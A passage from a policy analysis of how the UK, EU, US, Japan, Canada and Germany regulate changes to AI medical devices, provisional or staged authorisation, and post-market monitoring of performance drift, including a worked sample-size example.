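EU device law has no general equivalent of the American plan. The manufacturer of a certified device must tell its notified body about substantial changes. For the highest-risk devices, it also needs approval for any change that could affect safety or performance. A manufacturer can discuss updates with its notified body in advance, but the Medical Device Regulation doesn't give it a right to make them without review.

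The temporary concession for software self-declared under the old directive discourages updates even more, because it ends if the product's design or intended purpose changes significantly. Bug fixes are normally acceptable, but a company could lose the concession by making a major change to the algorithm, even if the change improves the product.

The AI Act is more permissive about planned changes. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications.

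This part of the Act will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and it won't override device law. The retrained mole detector might therefore need no new assessment under the AI Act but still need its notified body's approval under the Medical Device Regulation. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of device law that would reduce this mismatch by letting manufacturers agree a change control plan with their notified body.

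### Japan and Canada

Japan introduced plan-based approval before the United States passed its statute. Since September 2020, a manufacturer in Japan has been able to ask the authorities to confirm a plan for later changes, including the tests it will carry out. When the tests are complete, it notifies the authorities of each change instead of applying for a new approval. An American manufacturer, by contrast, mainly has to keep records of the updates it makes under a plan.

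Health Canada's guidance of February 2025 is closer to the American model. A Canadian manufacturer must normally get an amended licence before making a significant change to a device in either of the two highest risk classes. The guidance lets it include a change control plan in its licence application, again with a description of the changes, a protocol and an impact assessment. Once Health Canada has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without amending the licence, but it can't use the plan to add new medical uses.

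Canada did this without a new statute because Health Canada licenses these devices itself and can tell companies how it will treat a plan. The MHRA can't easily do the same, because approved bodies need a legal basis for not reassessing a changed device.

### What the UK has and what it plans

The UK helped develop the idea. In October 2023 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published five guiding principles for change control plans. A plan should be limited to specific changes, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent to the device's users, and managed throughout the product's life. The MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* presents such plans as a new way to manage the rapid changes common in software and AI. But the principles are not binding, and a British manufacturer that followed all five would still have to go back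 to its approved body after a significant change.

This gap has been known since at least 2021, when the MHRA consulted on device reform. The agency's *Chapter 10 Software as a medical device* records that some respondents suggested the Regulations should define "predetermined change control". In February 2026 the workshop report still described the MHRA's guidance on change control plans as high level and not yet put into practice. The following month, a peer asked what the government was doing to make AI suppliers tell the MHRA, hospitals and clinicians about significant changes to their models. Baroness Merron pointed to the National Commission in her answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026).

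The most concrete step came in May 2026, before the National Commission had reported. Draft regulations for Great Britain would introduce change control plans for software, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026). An approved body would have to approve the plan, and the manufacturer would add it to the device's technical file. The manufacturer could then make the planned changes without full recertification. The law firm reported that the government expected to adopt the regulations in December 2026 and bring them into force in June 2027, if Parliament agreed.

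In its September report, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare supported the same approach. It argued that, as devices adapt more, identifying every change before sale will become impractical under the current framework. According to HTN, the Commission wants the MHRA to give manufacturers clear ways to have future changes "prospectively managed and authorised". This could go further than the plans in the draft regulations. The Commission's *Summary minutes* (2026) show that commissioners asked in March whether one plan could cover a whole category of technology, and what performance data regulators would see. They also wanted to link plans to monitoring after sale.

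Robinson quotes the government's promise of a "new approach to managing changes", but the MHRA had not published the draft guidance by 5 December, so it is impossible to say how new the approach is. The workshop gives some idea of what the agency has been considering:

- Its draft flowchart starts with whether the intended purpose has changed, then looks at the product and the model, and finally at the impact.
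- Participants thought that a change which reduces human oversight was more likely to be significant, even if accuracy stayed the same.
- They also thought that a manufacturer shouldn't use a plan for any change that it can't monitor properly.
- They wanted guidance on when a problem found in use should stop a planned update.

If the MHRA adopts these ideas, its guidance on human oversight and monitoring could be more detailed than the joint principles. But the basic mechanism would still be the one the United States, Japan and Canada already have.

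| Where | Can a plan replace a new review? | Who agrees to the plan? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | yes, since 2020 | the national authorities | statute |
| US | yes | the FDA | statute since December 2022, with guidance for AI |
| South Korea | yes, since 2025 | the MFDS | statute on digital medical products |
| Canada | yes | Health Canada | guidance since February 2025, under general licensing powers |
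| EU | not generally under device law; in part under the AI Act from August 2028 | a notified body | regulation, with a reform of device law proposed |
| Great Britain | not yet | an approved body, under the draft | draft regulations of May 2026 |

A British change control plan would also be useless for many products. It would spare manufacturers recertification, but Class I software has no certificate, and its maker already decides alone whether an update is safe. Latham & Watkins expect most software to stay in Class I under the draft regulations. Change control plans will matter much more if the separate consultation on risk classes, due in 2027, leads to higher classes for diagnostic AI.

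For the products that do need a certificate, approved bodies will have to judge whether a company's tests would catch problems in updates that don't exist yet. That requires different skills from checking a finished product. Two bodies might also accept different pass marks for similar tools, which is less likely when a single regulator reviews every plan. The MHRA could reduce this risk by publishing worked examples and standard templates, both of which people at the workshop requested.

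Changes to some products will be hard to regulate even with good guidance. Eye2Gene, a research tool that analyses retinal scans to help identify inherited eye diseases, is meant to cover more genes as scientists discover them. The workshop's participants could not agree on whether adding a gene changes the tool's intended use. A plan also needs a fixed set of test cases to compare versions fairly. A set assembled today will contain no patients with a gene that the tool is later trained to recognise, and adding such patients would change the test.

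### When another company owns the model

A company that builds a medical tool on a general-purpose language model often rents access to that model from a large AI developer. The developer decides when to update or withdraw the model. A small medical company has little influence over either decision, even though it is legally responsible for the device.

One session of the MHRA workshop covered NHS Safe Summarisation, which uses a language model to summarise patients' records. The workshop distinguished the underlying model from the workflow that controls it, the information it receives and the settings it runs with. A change in any of these can affect the others. Participants thought a plan could cover small changes to the prompts (the company's instructions to the model). But they considered switching to another version of the underlying model riskier, and in most cases outside what a plan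 should allow.

That is a sensible precaution, but it could leave the manufacturer dependent on its supplier's schedule. If the supplier gave six months' notice before withdrawing the old model, and reassessing the device with the new one took nine months, hospitals would lose the tool for three months, even if the new model were better.

A manufacturer can partly protect itself by negotiating a contract that keeps one version available for several years. It can also choose a model with downloadable weights and run it on its own servers, where nobody else can alter it. The manufacturer would then have to secure and maintain the model itself, and would miss the supplier's later improvements.

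Regulators could instead allow a replacement model if it passed demanding tests that the plan set out in advance. Such tests are much harder to write for a summary than for a mole detector. A language model may produce a different summary from the same record each time, so the manufacturer has to run each case repeatedly. The manufacturer also has to count different kinds of error, which the workshop suggested should be invented facts, missing clinical information and misplaced emphasis. A second AI system could check thousands of summaries cheaply, but it might overlook the same errors as the first. An advance permission would be easier to justify for a narrow task, such as extracting medication names, than for summarising a whole medical history.

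Reversing a bad update is another problem. Participants wanted plans to state when a manufacturer would go back to an earlier version, but the manufacturer can't do that if the supplier has withdrawn it. A hospital that has reorganised its staff around the tool may also find it difficult to go back to working without AI.

The FDA has started to address this supply chain. On 18 August 2026 it released a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with comments due by 19 October (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The agency's earlier work on AI had mostly concerned predictive or adaptive machine learning, and the new paper's questions include change control (Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight*, 2026).

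One proposal is a "device master file" for the underlying model. Suppliers of materials and components have long used such files to give the FDA confidential information without showing it to the companies that buy from them. An AI developer could file details of its model in the same way, and several device makers could then refer to that file. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that the FDA would not be authorising the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show independently that its own product is safe and effective.

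The file would help most with the first authorisation. After that, someone still has to notice when the model changes. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* says monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own model. However, Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the controls the FDA's paper suggests for after sale may need new legal authority, and that the paper doesn't discuss whether its proposals fit within existing law.

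The paper is neither final nor draft guidance. American regulators have little practical experience to draw on, since, according to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way". British regulators are at a similar stage. Officials from both countries discussed frameworks for generative AI at a conference in Boston in October, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

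Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them technical information about what the models can and can't do. This should help a device maker decide what to test when a new version arrives, but the rule does not require the developer to keep the old version running during those tests.

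## Can an AI tool be used on patients before full approval?

A company in Britain can already try an unapproved AI tool on patients in a study. It must notify the MHRA at least 60 days before a clinical investigation begins, an ethics committee reviews the plan, and patients normally give their consent. The MHRA can also make a rare exception when a patient needs an unapproved device and no approved one would do. In either case, the company can't put the tool on general sale.

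The National Commission's "L-plate" scheme for staged authorisation would add a route between a study and full approval, allowing supervised use in ordinary care. When the MHRA announced the proposal in September, it said the scheme should give British patients "world-first access to promising new models".

### How L-plates for software might work

The National Commission proposes allowing AI tools to be used under supervision before full authorisation, roughly as learner drivers in Britain use a provisional licence. HTN reports that developers might work with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. These providers would apply extra risk controls, and the evidence they gathered would count towards full authorisation.

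Because the government has promised only to explore the idea, the MHRA still has to settle most of what a developer or hospital would need to know:

| Step | What the National Commission proposes | What the MHRA still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | promising new AI models | which risk classes qualify, how much evidence they need first, and whether the MHRA or an approved body admits them |
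| Hosts | providers that can demonstrate AI readiness | who judges readiness, and how many sites may take part |
| Limits | "tight guardrails" and extra risk controls | any cap on patients, tasks or time, and whether the company may charge |
| Supervision | "close supervision" | whether a clinician checks every result or only a sample |
| Full authorisation | proof of safety and performance in real use | the pass marks, and whether the tool must beat existing care |
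| Ending the permission | fuller authorisation for tools that do well | when a permission expires, what would suspend it, and what hospitals do after losing a tool |

These details affect each other, as the hypothetical mole detector shows. With a measured sensitivity of 92%, it needed results from about 700 people with skin cancer to pass the stricter version of its test. Suppose a clinic sees 100 people a week with suspicious moles, and six of them have cancer. One clinic would take more than two years to find 700 cancers, but five clinics would take a little over five months. A one-year permission limited to one clinic would therefore expire long before the developer had enough results to pass the stricter test.

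About 11,700 people would have used the tool by then, and at that sensitivity it would have missed 56 of the 700 cancers. How many of those 56 patients were harmed would depend on the supervision. A dermatologist who examined everybody would probably catch most of the missed cancers, but the tool would save hardly any time. If she examined only the people it flagged, the 56 would go home reassured, and their cancers would go undetected until they grew. The scheme would have to follow up the people the tool had cleared, or it would overestimate the tool's sensitivity.

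One compromise is to check every result at first and only a sample later. Accurx already does something similar with its note-taking tool. One of its executives told Healthcare Management that clinicians check each note and the company also reviews a random sample every month. But errors in notes are easier to find, because the clinician was in the room. Checking the mole detector's results requires a biopsy or waiting to see what happens.

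The maker of a self-declared product in Class I, the lowest risk class, can already sell it throughout Great Britain, so it would gain nothing from a supervised trial at a few hospitals. Until the government reforms the risk classes, staged authorisation would mainly suit products that need an approved body's certificate. Some Class I products would face fewer restrictions than products under staged authorisation, despite having weaker evidence.

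### What the AI Airlock has tested

The MHRA has more experience with its regulatory sandbox, the AI Airlock, which began as a pilot in 2024. The Airlock tests the rules as well as the products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* describes it as a safe, structured environment in which the agency can learn how current regulation works in practice.

The pilot took five products, announced in December 2024:

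- Lenus Health's software predicts which people with chronic lung disease are likely to get worse.
- Philips tested a tool that drafts the concluding summary of a radiology report.
- SmartGuideline answers clinicians' questions using official clinical guidelines.
- OncoFlow helps teams of specialists plan cancer treatment.
- Newton's Tree contributed a service that monitors other companies' AI in hospitals.

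The MHRA wanted to learn how developers can detect invented facts, how much a tool has to explain to its users, and how to spot problems after deployment. The pilot produced lessons about testing methods but no decision on whether any of the five products should be on sale.

Seven products joined Phase 2 in autumn 2025, and its report came out in June 2026. It focused on managing and monitoring changes, validating performance, and keeping products within their intended purpose. Its participants included the makers of the TORTUS note-taker, the DeepX mole assessment tool and Eye2Gene.

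Much of this work was done through discussion. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* describes the February workshop on device changes as an "interactive, focussed roundtable workshop". NHS England put its own language model tool through the programme to explore how future rules could allow more frequent updates, as Templeman-Coleman (2026) explains in *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock*. Such exercises are an inexpensive way to find gaps in the rules without putting patients at risk, but they can't show how a tired doctor will use a tool at night. The MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026) similarly concludes from phase 2 that real-world performance is hard to reproduce in a controlled setting.

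Phase 3 opened in October 2026. The MHRA says this phase will examine how companies and hospitals can monitor devices and manage them safely after deployment. Denniston told Healthcare Today that the choice of subject was "an early sign" of the shift in practice towards overseeing products throughout their lives.

A place in the Airlock does not give a company permission to sell its product. If the product needed a certificate before it entered, it still needs one afterwards. TORTUS was free to sell its self-declared note-taker whether or not it was in the sandbox. None of the three phases so far has been an early-access scheme. A later phase may well test the rules for staged authorisation, since the National Commission wants regulators to use sandboxes more widely, including to develop safe ways of deploying AI.

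### Germany's apps on trial

Germany has the best record to learn from. A December 2019 law allows doctors to prescribe certain health apps and requires the statutory insurers, which cover about 73 million people, to pay for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices keeps the list of eligible apps and added the first ones in autumn 2020.

A manufacturer with good evidence of benefit can apply for a permanent listing. One with only preliminary data can apply for a provisional listing if it has a plan for a proper study, written by an independent scientific institution. The provisional listing lasts up to a year, and the institute can extend it by up to another year. If the study succeeds, the app stays on the list. Otherwise, insurers stop paying for new prescriptions.

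By the end of 2024, the insurers' national association had counted 68 apps since the list began. Only 12 had enough evidence to be listed permanently from the start. Of the 56 that started provisionally, roughly half had become permanent, nine had left the list, and the remaining 20 or so were still on trial. About three in four of the apps whose trial period had ended had therefore gained a permanent listing. One of the first to leave, in 2022, was M-sense, a migraine app whose trial found no clear benefit over a simpler version.

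That result is fairly encouraging because it shows that a regulator can remove products when a deadline passes. The insurers are more critical. They had spent €234 million on the apps by the end of 2024, and for the first year they pay a price largely set by the manufacturer, even if nobody has yet shown that the app works. The studies also have weaknesses. Most rely on patients' own reports of how they feel, and patients usually know whether they have been using an app.

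Germany's success rate is a poor guide to what British staged authorisation will achieve. Every German app has a CE mark before it joins the list, so its maker has already had to show that it is safe and performs as intended. The trial tests whether the app helps patients enough for insurers to pay for it. Most of the apps also make little use of AI. They guide people through exercises or therapy for conditions such as back pain and depression. A useless one mainly wastes money and time, which is less serious than the deaths that can result when a scan reader misses tumours.

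England has a similar scheme. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments to use, can recommend a promising digital product for a limited period while hospitals collect more evidence. In May 2025 it recommended DERM, an AI tool that assesses skin lesions, for three years on this basis. A NICE recommendation does not replace device approval, though, and DERM already had its certificate.

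### Two steps in Japan

In November 2023, Japan's health ministry published guidance on approving medical software in two steps. At the first step, the company makes a modest claim based on early evidence. It might only have to show that a diagnostic program measures something accurately, or that a small trial suggests a treatment app works. After this first approval, the company can sell the product and study it in ordinary care. If the results are good, it applies for a second approval with a stronger claim.

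This solves one of the MHRA's problems. A Japanese company at the first step already has a narrow approval, and its label should cover only what the evidence supports. A doctor can see from the label what remains unproven. But the approach works best for products with a modest use that is valuable in itself. Software that measures the size of a nodule is useful even if nobody knows whether it can tell a harmless nodule from cancer. It is harder to think of a modest version of a chatbot that diagnoses patients.

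The Japanese scheme is three years younger than Germany's and does not yet have a comparable record of how many products reach the second step.

### American studies and pilots

In the United States, the usual way to use an unapproved device is under an investigational device exemption, which Congress created in 1976. If a study poses a significant risk, the FDA and an ethics board must agree to it. For other studies, the board's agreement is generally enough. Patients normally give informed consent, and the company may not promote the device or charge more than it needs to recover its costs.

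This route can produce good evidence from ordinary clinics. Before the FDA authorised software for diabetic eye disease in 2018, its developer tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The trial gives some reason to doubt that AI developers need a new kind of permission to learn how their products perform outside a research hospital.

The FDA has also tried to go further, by assessing a company's general standards instead of examining each product in detail and relying more on data collected after sale. In 2017 it chose nine companies, including Apple, Roche and Samsung, to pilot this approach, called Pre-Cert. It ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that it couldn't run such a programme properly without new powers from Congress. British ministers are in a better position, because they can change the device regulations without a new Act.

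A newer pilot, TEMPO, is the closest of these schemes to the British proposal. The FDA announced it in December 2025 for digital devices that help people with common chronic conditions, such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. It planned to pick up to ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. A participant can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while patients use the device and the company reports data on the results. The devices must be part of care under a new Medicare payment scheme, which was due to start in July 2026, so it is too early for results on patients' health. But the FDA had set out conditions for supervised early use ten months before the British government agreed to explore the idea.

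### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

The AI Act required every EU member state to have at least one AI sandbox by August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus extended the deadline by about a year. Spain had already opened one and selected 12 systems for it in 2025, some of them medical devices.

A company in one of these sandboxes agrees a testing plan with the authorities. If it follows the plan in good faith, they won't fine it for breaking the AI Act, but it remains liable for harm to other people. At the end it receives a report on what it did and learned, and it can show this to a notified body. The report may shorten the later assessment, but it doesn't replace the CE mark. An EU sandbox is therefore much more like the AI Airlock than staged authorisation, though the Airlock has no basis in an Act of Parliament.

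### Would British patients get "world-first access"?

Taken as a claim about the scheme, "world-first" would be wrong. Several countries had some form of supervised or provisional use before October 2026, though the schemes differ in how much a product must prove before it enters:

| Scheme | Started or announced | Approved as a device on entry? | Where patients encounter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US investigational exemption | 1976 | no | a study |
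| German provisional listing | 2020 | yes | ordinary care |
| Japanese two-step approval | 2023 | yes, for a limited claim | ordinary care |
| UK AI Airlock | 2024 | not necessarily | mostly simulations and controlled tests |
| US TEMPO pilot | 2025 | not necessarily | ordinary care |
| UK staged authorisation | not yet started | not fully | ordinary care |

But the MHRA's phrase is about access to new models, so the promise could hold for an individual product even if Britain borrowed the whole scheme. A fair test would compare the date a British patient first used each product that enters the scheme in ordinary care with the earliest such date abroad. If the British date came first for most products, the MHRA would have kept its promise. No product has entered yet, so the comparison can't be made.

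Britain could plausibly win some of these races, because the NHS is a very large customer and early results from British hospitals could help a company win approval elsewhere. But a quick authorisation won't help much if hospitals are slow to buy. techUK told the MHRA that companies face several further rounds of assurance and procurement at individual NHS trusts, and that even a well-designed regulatory framework may not lead to use. In Germany, once an app is on a single national list, every statutory insurer has to pay for it. Britain would need an equivalent, at least for the hospitals that host learners.

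Any promise to "UK patients" would also be difficult to keep in Northern Ireland, where devices need a CE mark that a staged British authorisation would not provide. Patients in Belfast might have to wait for European approval while patients in Liverpool used the product, unless the UK and the EU agreed an exception or the company ran a formal study in Belfast.

Being first also carries a risk. When a product has been in use abroad for two years, British regulators can look at what went wrong there, but the first patients in the world to use a product don't have that protection. A country that wants its patients to be first needs unusually good supervision.

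### Does early use justify the risk?

The best argument for staged authorisation is that tests before sale can miss important problems. Google's software for diabetic eye disease worked very well on the images researchers used to develop it, but when Google tried it in clinics in Thailand, it rejected about a fifth of the photographs, partly because nurses had taken them in poor light. Haris Shuaib, who runs the monitoring company Newton's Tree, says in the MHRA's September release that his company sees performance change once systems are in routine use. He has a commercial interest in saying this, but the Thai experience and the lesson from the Airlock both support him.

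Sceptics can reply that a conventional trial would find these problems too, with patients' consent and an ethics committee. The objection is serious for a product like the American eye software, which did one job and stayed the same throughout the trial. It is less convincing for a tool that works differently at each hospital and is updated every few months. Results from ten sites may be a poor guide to the eleventh, and the version tested may be obsolete by the time they come out. The case for staged authorisation is therefore strongest for products that change a lot, which are also the hardest to supervise.

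Speed also matters, because if a tool does detect strokes earlier, patients who have a stroke while it awaits approval miss that benefit. techUK also warns that slow compliance can "push clinicians and patients toward unregulated alternatives", which is plausible given the popularity of general chatbots. Denniston argues in *The future regulation of AI in healthcare* that people do not try to live in "absolute safety" in normal life.

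He is right about that, but people usually have some idea of the risks they accept, whereas staged authorisation is for tools whose performance nobody yet knows. The delay harms patients only if the tool is good. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis warning that hundreds of American hospitals were already using, and found that it missed two thirds of cases at their own hospital. A supervised start at a few hospitals might have revealed this before the rest switched it on. The example therefore supports staged authorisation over unrestricted use, but it also shows that a promising tool may not turn out to be good.

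The public seems to want more proof than provisional approval implies. The Health Foundation and the polling company Ipsos held workshops with 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York in March and April 2026. According to the MHRA, accuracy was their top priority and human oversight was a critical condition for using AI. A group this small can't represent the whole country, but they had several sessions to think about the subject, which few survey respondents get. They might accept a provisionally approved tool if a doctor checks its every decision, but probably not one that works alone while its accuracy is still uncertain.

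Consent is harder to arrange than in a study, where people know they are taking part. A patient who goes for an X-ray may not know that the software reading it is provisional. For some products, a right to refuse would also have limited effect. Software that moves urgent X-rays to the top of the queue changes how long everyone waits, including patients who refused. Individual consent wouldn't really work for these tools, but hospitals could tell patients clearly about them and put the decision to an independent committee.

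The rules depend partly on whether staged use counts as research. If it does, an ethics committee would normally review it. If it counts as ordinary care, the scheme will need its own safeguards. The Health Research Authority's *HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) records that the authority had asked the National Commission for more clarity on when AI activities count as research. In *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), the authority's chief executive said that research governance and device regulation should remain "connected". Without that connection, a company could avoid ethical review by describing an experiment as a deployment.

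Supervision also takes staff. BMJ Group's *Regulating AI in healthcare* questions whether regulatory capacity can keep up as the NHS moves from small pilots to use across the whole system. The MHRA could respond by admitting only a few products at a time, which would be safer, but most patients would get new AI no sooner than they do now.

Finally, products may stay provisional. An AI developer might be content with a permission that brings in customers without requiring full proof, and hospitals that depend on the tool might press the regulator to extend the permission. In Japan, another kind of product stayed provisional for years. HeartSheet, a treatment that places a patient's own muscle cells on a failing heart, received conditional approval for five years in 2015, and Japan later added three more. In 2024 an expert panel decided that the evidence still did not show that it worked.

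A fixed expiry date is the obvious remedy, and Germany's experience suggests it can work. The developer would have to submit its results by that date or lose the permission, with at most one short extension. The MHRA would also need to require hospitals to keep a way of working without the tool, or the deadline might be very hard to enforce.

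## Who detects an AI device that fails in use, and what can regulators do?

Once an AI tool is on general sale, the manufacturer is mainly responsible for noticing that it has stopped working well. Great Britain, the EU and the United States all legally require manufacturers to monitor their products and report serious incidents. These rules suit products that visibly break, but an AI tool may just become less accurate, and regulators rarely receive the figures that would show this.

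### A software upgrade in Scotland

Performance drift is a change in an AI system's accuracy as patients, equipment, practice or software change.

In a study published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, Clarisse de Vries and colleagues ran a commercial AI tool on the stored mammograms of about 56,000 women who had attended breast screening in north-east Scotland between 2016 and 2019. The mammography machines had a software upgrade during that period. The AI stayed the same, but it flagged roughly three times as many women for further tests after the upgrade. The researchers corrected this by setting a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software. The tool played no part in the women's care, so it harmed none of them.

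In a working clinic, staff would soon notice three times as many recalls. If an upgrade instead made the tool flag fewer women, staff might not notice that some women with cancer were being sent home reassured.

Incident reports are unlikely to reveal a failure of that kind. A woman whose cancer the tool missed might find a lump two years later, but her doctors would have no particular reason to suspect the software, because radiologists miss cancers too and some tumours grow between screenings. Even a doctor who went back to the original scan would see only one missed cancer, and a tool that finds 90% of cancers is expected to miss some. The fault shows up only when somebody counts the misses across many patients.

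A public body that answered the National Commission's call for evidence asked for continuous surveillance of false negatives (cases the tool missed) and near-misses, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*. Other respondents complained that staff report too few incidents and that reporting varies between settings.

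### What manufacturers must already do in Great Britain

The surveillance regulations that took effect on 16 June 2025 require every manufacturer to have a plan for collecting and analysing information about its device in use. They also apply to CE-marked devices, but not to units that went on the market before that date, which remain under older, looser duties.

A manufacturer must report a serious incident to the MHRA within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. An incident can be serious if the device could have harmed someone, even if it didn't. Indirect harm also counts, which is important for diagnostic software.

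The manufacturer must also write regular reports on what its surveillance has found. How often depends on the risk class:

| Class | How often the manufacturer must update its report | Who reviews it? |
|---|---|---|
| I | every three years | the MHRA, if it asks |
| IIa | every two years | an approved body |
| IIb and III | every year | an approved body |

For the many British AI products that their makers have placed in Class I, this means one report every three years, which the company may never share. In that time, a tool's performance could drift and its maker could update it a dozen times.

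The duty that comes closest to dealing with drift is trend reporting. A manufacturer must tell the MHRA if certain kinds of incident become significantly more frequent or more severe, even when no single case would need a report. In principle this covers a skin cancer detector that starts to miss more melanomas. But the manufacturer has to know about the misses and how many patients with melanoma the tool examined. Hospitals hold most of that information, and the regulations don't require them to share it.

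Patients and health professionals can report problems themselves through the Yellow Card scheme, which the government set up for medicines in 1964 after the thalidomide disaster. NHS staff in Scotland and Northern Ireland report device problems to their own national centres. For most people reporting is voluntary. Yellow Card works best when somebody suspects the product. A patient who develops a rash the day after starting a new drug will probably suspect the drug, but a patient who is diagnosed late may not know that an AI tool analysed the scan.

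### What the National Commission would add

The National Commission wants AI devices to be monitored continuously in real use. According to HTN, the Commission's recommendations include more regular performance reports, processes for manufacturers to report deteriorating performance and emerging risks, and improvements to Yellow Card. Companies would then report how well their tools perform, whereas under the present rules the regulator has to infer this from the incidents somebody happened to notice.

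The MHRA has yet to settle important details about reporting. HTN describes processes "allowing" manufacturers to report degradation, which is weaker than requiring them to. A useful performance report should also state how many patients with the disease the tool examined, how the company found out about the ones it missed, and whether results differed between hospitals or groups of patients. Without this information, a company could report every month that it had received no complaints, even if the tool was missing cases.

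*Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, 2026) shows that the commissioners agreed in March to consider how to build monitoring into AI systems that will be able to produce other AI systems, as well as linking change control plans to monitoring. Without that link, a manufacturer might change its product before anyone had enough results to judge the previous version.

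According to its minutes, the National AI Commission discussed giving professionals and hospitals better feedback on the incidents they report at a meeting in December 2025. Commissioners also discussed overseeing AI that companies sell directly to consumers, where there may be no clinician to notice a mistake. Coates (2026) wrote in *Tougher UK penalties proposed for AI health firms over safety breaches* that healthcare providers and the public could hear sooner about possible problems with a device.

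Another recommendation would let the public search for safety information about a specific AI device, including adverse incidents. The MHRA says this would build on tools such as its interactive Drug Analysis Profiles, which show the suspected side effects reported for each medicine.

A search tool would be an improvement, but people could easily misread its results. A product used in 100 hospitals will collect more reports than one used in two, even if it is safer. A supplier will also look worse if the hospitals using its product check carefully for errors. The MHRA could reduce both problems by publishing the number of patients examined alongside the number of incidents. It would get the patient numbers from the performance reports if it asked for them.

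The government accepted all of this in October but had not yet required manufacturers to do any of it. The third phase of the AI Airlock is to test monitoring methods.

### How many patients does it take to notice?

Suppose a tool found 90% of patients with a disease when it went on sale, and now finds only 85%. A company wants a statistical test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time if nothing has changed, and detects a fall of this size 80% of the time. The usual formula gives the number of patients with the disease that it must follow up:

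n = (1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15))² ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 250

The 1.645 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. The square roots measure how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many patients.

Among 250 patients with the disease, the tool would miss about 25 at its original sensitivity and 37 or 38 at the lower one. Either number could easily vary by five by chance, so the company might investigate once it had counted about 33 misses.

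All 250 people must have the disease, so if 1% of scans show it, the company needs results from about 25,000 scans. A hospital that does 10,000 such scans a year would take two and a half years to collect them, and by then the tool would have missed 12 or 13 more patients than it should have. Few hospitals would keep the same version of the software for that long.

If 25 such hospitals pooled their results, they would reach 25,000 scans in about five weeks. The fall would still cause 12 or 13 extra missed diagnoses before the alarm, but across all 25 hospitals combined. If each hospital waited for its own data, the total would be more than 300.

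Pooling can hide a failure at a single hospital, though. If the tool deteriorated at only one of the 25 hospitals, perhaps because that hospital bought a new scanner, sensitivity across the pool would fall from 90% to 89.8%. The hospitals would need roughly 14 million scans to detect such a small change, which would take more than 50 years. Somebody therefore has to break the results down by hospital, scanner and patient group, but detecting a change takes longer in each smaller group. Comparing scanner models across the whole pool is a reasonable compromise and would probably have caught the Scottish problem.

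Frequent checks also raise the risk of false alarms. If the company runs a separate test on each month's data, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, a tool that works properly has a 46% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year. The company can make the test stricter, but it will then need data from more patients. Even with "continuous" monitoring, evidence of a problem may take months to arrive if the disease is rare.

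The calculation also assumes that the company learns the correct diagnosis for every patient, including those the tool clears, who may not return for years. An easier check is to track the share of scans that the tool flags, which requires no follow-up and would have revealed the threefold jump in Scotland almost at once. But this check is nearly useless for detecting the fall in this example, because if the tool also flags 10% of healthy patients, the share of all scans it flags would only go from 10.8% to 10.75%.

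A hospital can and should check that its scanner and software work together. Measuring a modest loss of sensitivity is a job for the manufacturer or a national body with data from many hospitals.

### The EU has similar duties

Great Britain's 2025 rules for monitoring devices in use largely follow the EU's, which took effect four years earlier. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has required a surveillance plan, trend reports and periodic safety reports since 2021. Manufacturers must also report serious incidents to national authorities, within the same limits of 15, ten and two days as in Britain.

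UK and EU rules may now diverge again. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of device law that would give manufacturers 30 days to report most serious incidents and require some periodic reports less often. The UK would then have the shorter deadline, but an extra two weeks makes little difference when the problem took two years to discover.

Classification makes a bigger difference. The EU's Rule 11 puts most diagnostic software in Class IIa or higher, so makers of this software must produce a safety report at least every two years, and a notified body might notice a problem. The maker of a similar British product in Class I must produce a report only every three years and has no outside reviewer.

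The AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's life. This requirement is close to what the National Commission recommends and is already law, although it won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

The AI Act has its own duty to report serious incidents, but for medical devices this duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination. Manufacturers will continue to report deaths and injuries under device law. This division avoids duplicate reports, except where one failure falls under both laws. For example, if a skin cancer detector works badly on dark skin and a patient dies, the manufacturer may have to report the failure as both a death and a case of discrimination.

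### American reports, recalls and ordered studies

American manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The limit is five working days when the company must act quickly to prevent a serious risk to the public. Hospitals have ten working days to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer about a death that a device may have caused, and to tell the manufacturer about a serious injury.

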